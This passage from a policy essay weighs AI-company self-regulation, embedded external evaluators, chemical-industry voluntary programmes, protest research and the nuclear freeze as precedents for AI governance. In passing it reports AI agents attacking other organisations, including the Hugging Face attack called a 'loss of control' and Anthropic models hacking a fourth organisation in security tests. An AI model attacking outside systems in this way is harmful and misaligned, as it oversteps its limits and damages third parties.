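OpenAI has done less to keep Altman's matching promise. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, while Apollo will stay four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that nobody has set standards for this kind of evaluation yet,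 that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI called METR's assignment "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but has not met Altman's commitment. But the company was under considerable pressure. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

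Evaluators can find more when they have more time inside a company. Three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

Evaluators reduce the risk only if someone acts on what they find. The best test so far is METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's progress is accelerating. The study began before the company's September promise. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company made heavy redactions, but METR was free to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

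Outsiders would not have learned about the acceleration in such detail without Anthropic's cooperation. NPR reported that the study led to calls for new regulation, and Anthropic announced its training delay 25 days after the study appeared. The company may already have planned the delay, so the study is stronger evidence that access informs the public than that it slows companies down.

### Whether self-regulation delays a law

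Voluntary measures could make things worse if they persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. In 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found in survey experiments on American citizens, activists and government officials that even modest voluntary steps by companies reduced support for regulation. The experiments measured opinions about environmental rules rather than legislative votes, but they show the worry is reasonable.

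The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American trade association made its members adopt a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In its early years the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were cutting their pollution more slowly than other chemical firms.

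Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared similar plants between 1988 and 2001, accounting for firms' choice of whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of cuts. But the same researchers found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants each year, or 69%.

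The difference is probably because an accident wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary programmes work best where a failure would hurt the firm. An AI agent that attacks another company embarrasses its developer and exposes it to lawsuits, so the developer has good reason to prevent a repeat. The risk of a global catastrophe is more like pollution, because the firm gets the profit from moving faster but shares the danger with 8 billion people.

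Responsible Care did not stop Congress from ordering rules in 1990 that made plants with dangerous chemicals plan to prevent accidents, or from creating a board to investigate them. The programme may have weakened those rules or delayed others, but we cannot observe what Congress would have done without it. Researchers could judge the programme only because a 1986 law had forced plants to publish what they released.

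In AI, several voluntary practices have become state law:

| Practice | Who did or promised it voluntarily | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic in 2023; twelve firms by 2025 | California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 |
| Publishing a report with each new model | OpenAI, Google and others by 2023 | The same three states |
| Hiring an outside auditor | The accord's six signatories, by the end of 2026 | Illinois from 2028 |
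| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic in 2023; the signatories at Seoul in 2024 | None of the three |

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California and New York and for Europe's AI Act. Legislators would have found it harder to require such documents if nobody had written one. But the states mostly adopted what leading firms already did and left out the pause, which would have burdened the firms most. With audits, the law came first, as Illinois passed its requirement two months before the accord.

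Writing a voluntary promise into law can also encourage firms to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, so a vaguer framework carries less legal risk. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than eight weeks after the California law took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the law was the cause, since the company gave competition as its reason and could easily afford the fine. The state also requires developers to justify an important change to their frameworks within thirty days, but it does not require them to list every commitment they have altered, which Zhu recommends. A law that set a minimum standard would remove the incentive to be vague.

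Self-regulation has given opponents of an AI law an argument in Congress. Speaker Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules, and he wanted a partnership with the industry. Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine or airplanes, Common Dreams reported. The Senate's AI talks had stalled by the day Trump signed the accord, so the accord did not cause the deadlock, but it could make the deadlock easier to tolerate. However, the accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law, and an advocate of audits told CityNews that state laws were increasing the pressure on Congress.

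The AI record therefore gives good evidence that voluntary practices shape what a law requires, but weak evidence about whether they bring the law sooner. Campaigners can make delay less likely by citing each voluntary step as proof that a legal duty is practical.

### Whether disruptive protest wins support

Protesters cannot make a company do anything, so they depend on changing what voters, legislators or employees do. The best evidence that protest can do this comes from comparing rainy and dry places, because rain keeps people at home without otherwise changing their politics. On April 15, 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Andreas Madestam and colleagues found in 2013 that where dry weather produced larger rallies, Republicans did better in the 2010 midterms, gaining seven to fourteen votes for each additional protester. Members of Congress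 from those areas also voted more conservatively.

These rallies were lawful, and a major party was ready to benefit from them. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 also covers nonviolent lawbreaking, such as sit-ins. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violence from other differences between places, so this is fairly strong evidence that violence backfires.

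Disruption without violence has more mixed results. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments with 3,399 people, who read about or watched different kinds of protest. People supported a movement less when its members blocked a highway or damaged property than when the protest was milder, mainly because they identified less with the protesters. Such experiments isolate the effect of the tactic well, but the researchers showed participants the mild protests, whereas in real life a quiet march may get no coverage.

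Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same group of about 1,400 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not change. The increase was small, and nearly everyone had heard about the blockade, so there was no good comparison group.

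If AI follows the same pattern, a blockade could make Stop AI less popular and still win some support for groups that only lobby lawfully. But those groups would have to turn that support into a law, and the British evidence does not show that disruption makes people want one. Climate change was already familiar to the British public. A blockade might do more for a cause that few people have heard of, though that description fits AI risk less well now than it did in early 2025.

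### The nuclear freeze

In the first week of December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. CityNews reported that the group is spending at least $1 million and has modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement. That movement began in 1980, when the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons.

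The campaign for a nuclear freeze was one of the most popular protest movements in American history. Up to a million people marched for a freeze in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze in October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it. No freeze took effect, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986.

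Supporters can still point to a 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Historians such as Lawrence Wittner argue that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into serious negotiations. In November 1981, after very large marches in Western Europe, Reagan proposed that both sides give up their land-based medium-range missiles. Several of his advisers expected the Soviets to refuse, which they did at first. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, later accepted much the same terms. Other historians give most of the credit to him or to Reagan's own horror of nuclear war. Reagan might not have made the offer without the protests, but it would probably have failed without a new Soviet leader. The movement is therefore moderate evidence that protest can change what a government proposes, but poor evidence that it can win a halt.

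AI is also a harder case than nuclear missiles in some ways. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but they can't show what a data centre is training. Congress also paid for the American missiles and could refuse to buy more, as it did when it limited the MX missile to 50 instead of the 100 that Reagan wanted. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop it. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, believes that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. That works if the firms pause voluntarily, but if the pause needs a law, campaigners must first get through the same deadlock that has blocked other legislation.

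The nuclear freeze was popular in polls and referendums, but most voters did not choose a president because of it. Similarly, most Americans want slower AI development but rank the subject well below the economy.

### AI protests, resignations and open letters

No published study seems to isolate the effect of an AI protest on opinion or policy. The visible results are modest. Stop AI blocked the door of an office that was closed for the weekend, and the hunger strikers got neither the meeting nor the promise they asked for. The protests may have changed some employees' or reporters' minds, but nobody has measured this.

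The best-known open letter, from March 2023, asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major lab announced a pause. Elon Musk signed it and launched a rival AI company, xAI, within four months. The letter drew wider attention to the danger before Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November. ChatGPT's sudden success was also drawing attention to it, so the summit might well have happened anyway.

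Jacob Coxon's resignation looks more influential, and The Business Times reported that it helped bring anxiety about AI into the mainstream. But how much it did by itself is unclear, because Anthropic disclosed the next day that its models had hacked a fourth organisation during security tests, and OpenAI's chief scientist published his own warning that week. The government has not built the tools that the July staff petition asked for.

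The clearest successes came from narrow demands. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements with former employees after public criticism, and Greg Brockman withdrew his $25 million political donation after staff protests. Each demand was specific, and its target could meet it immediately. OpenAI and Brockman had little other reason to give way, so the pressure probably caused both concessions. Neither concession made a model safer, although the first left former employees freer to warn the public about unsafe models.
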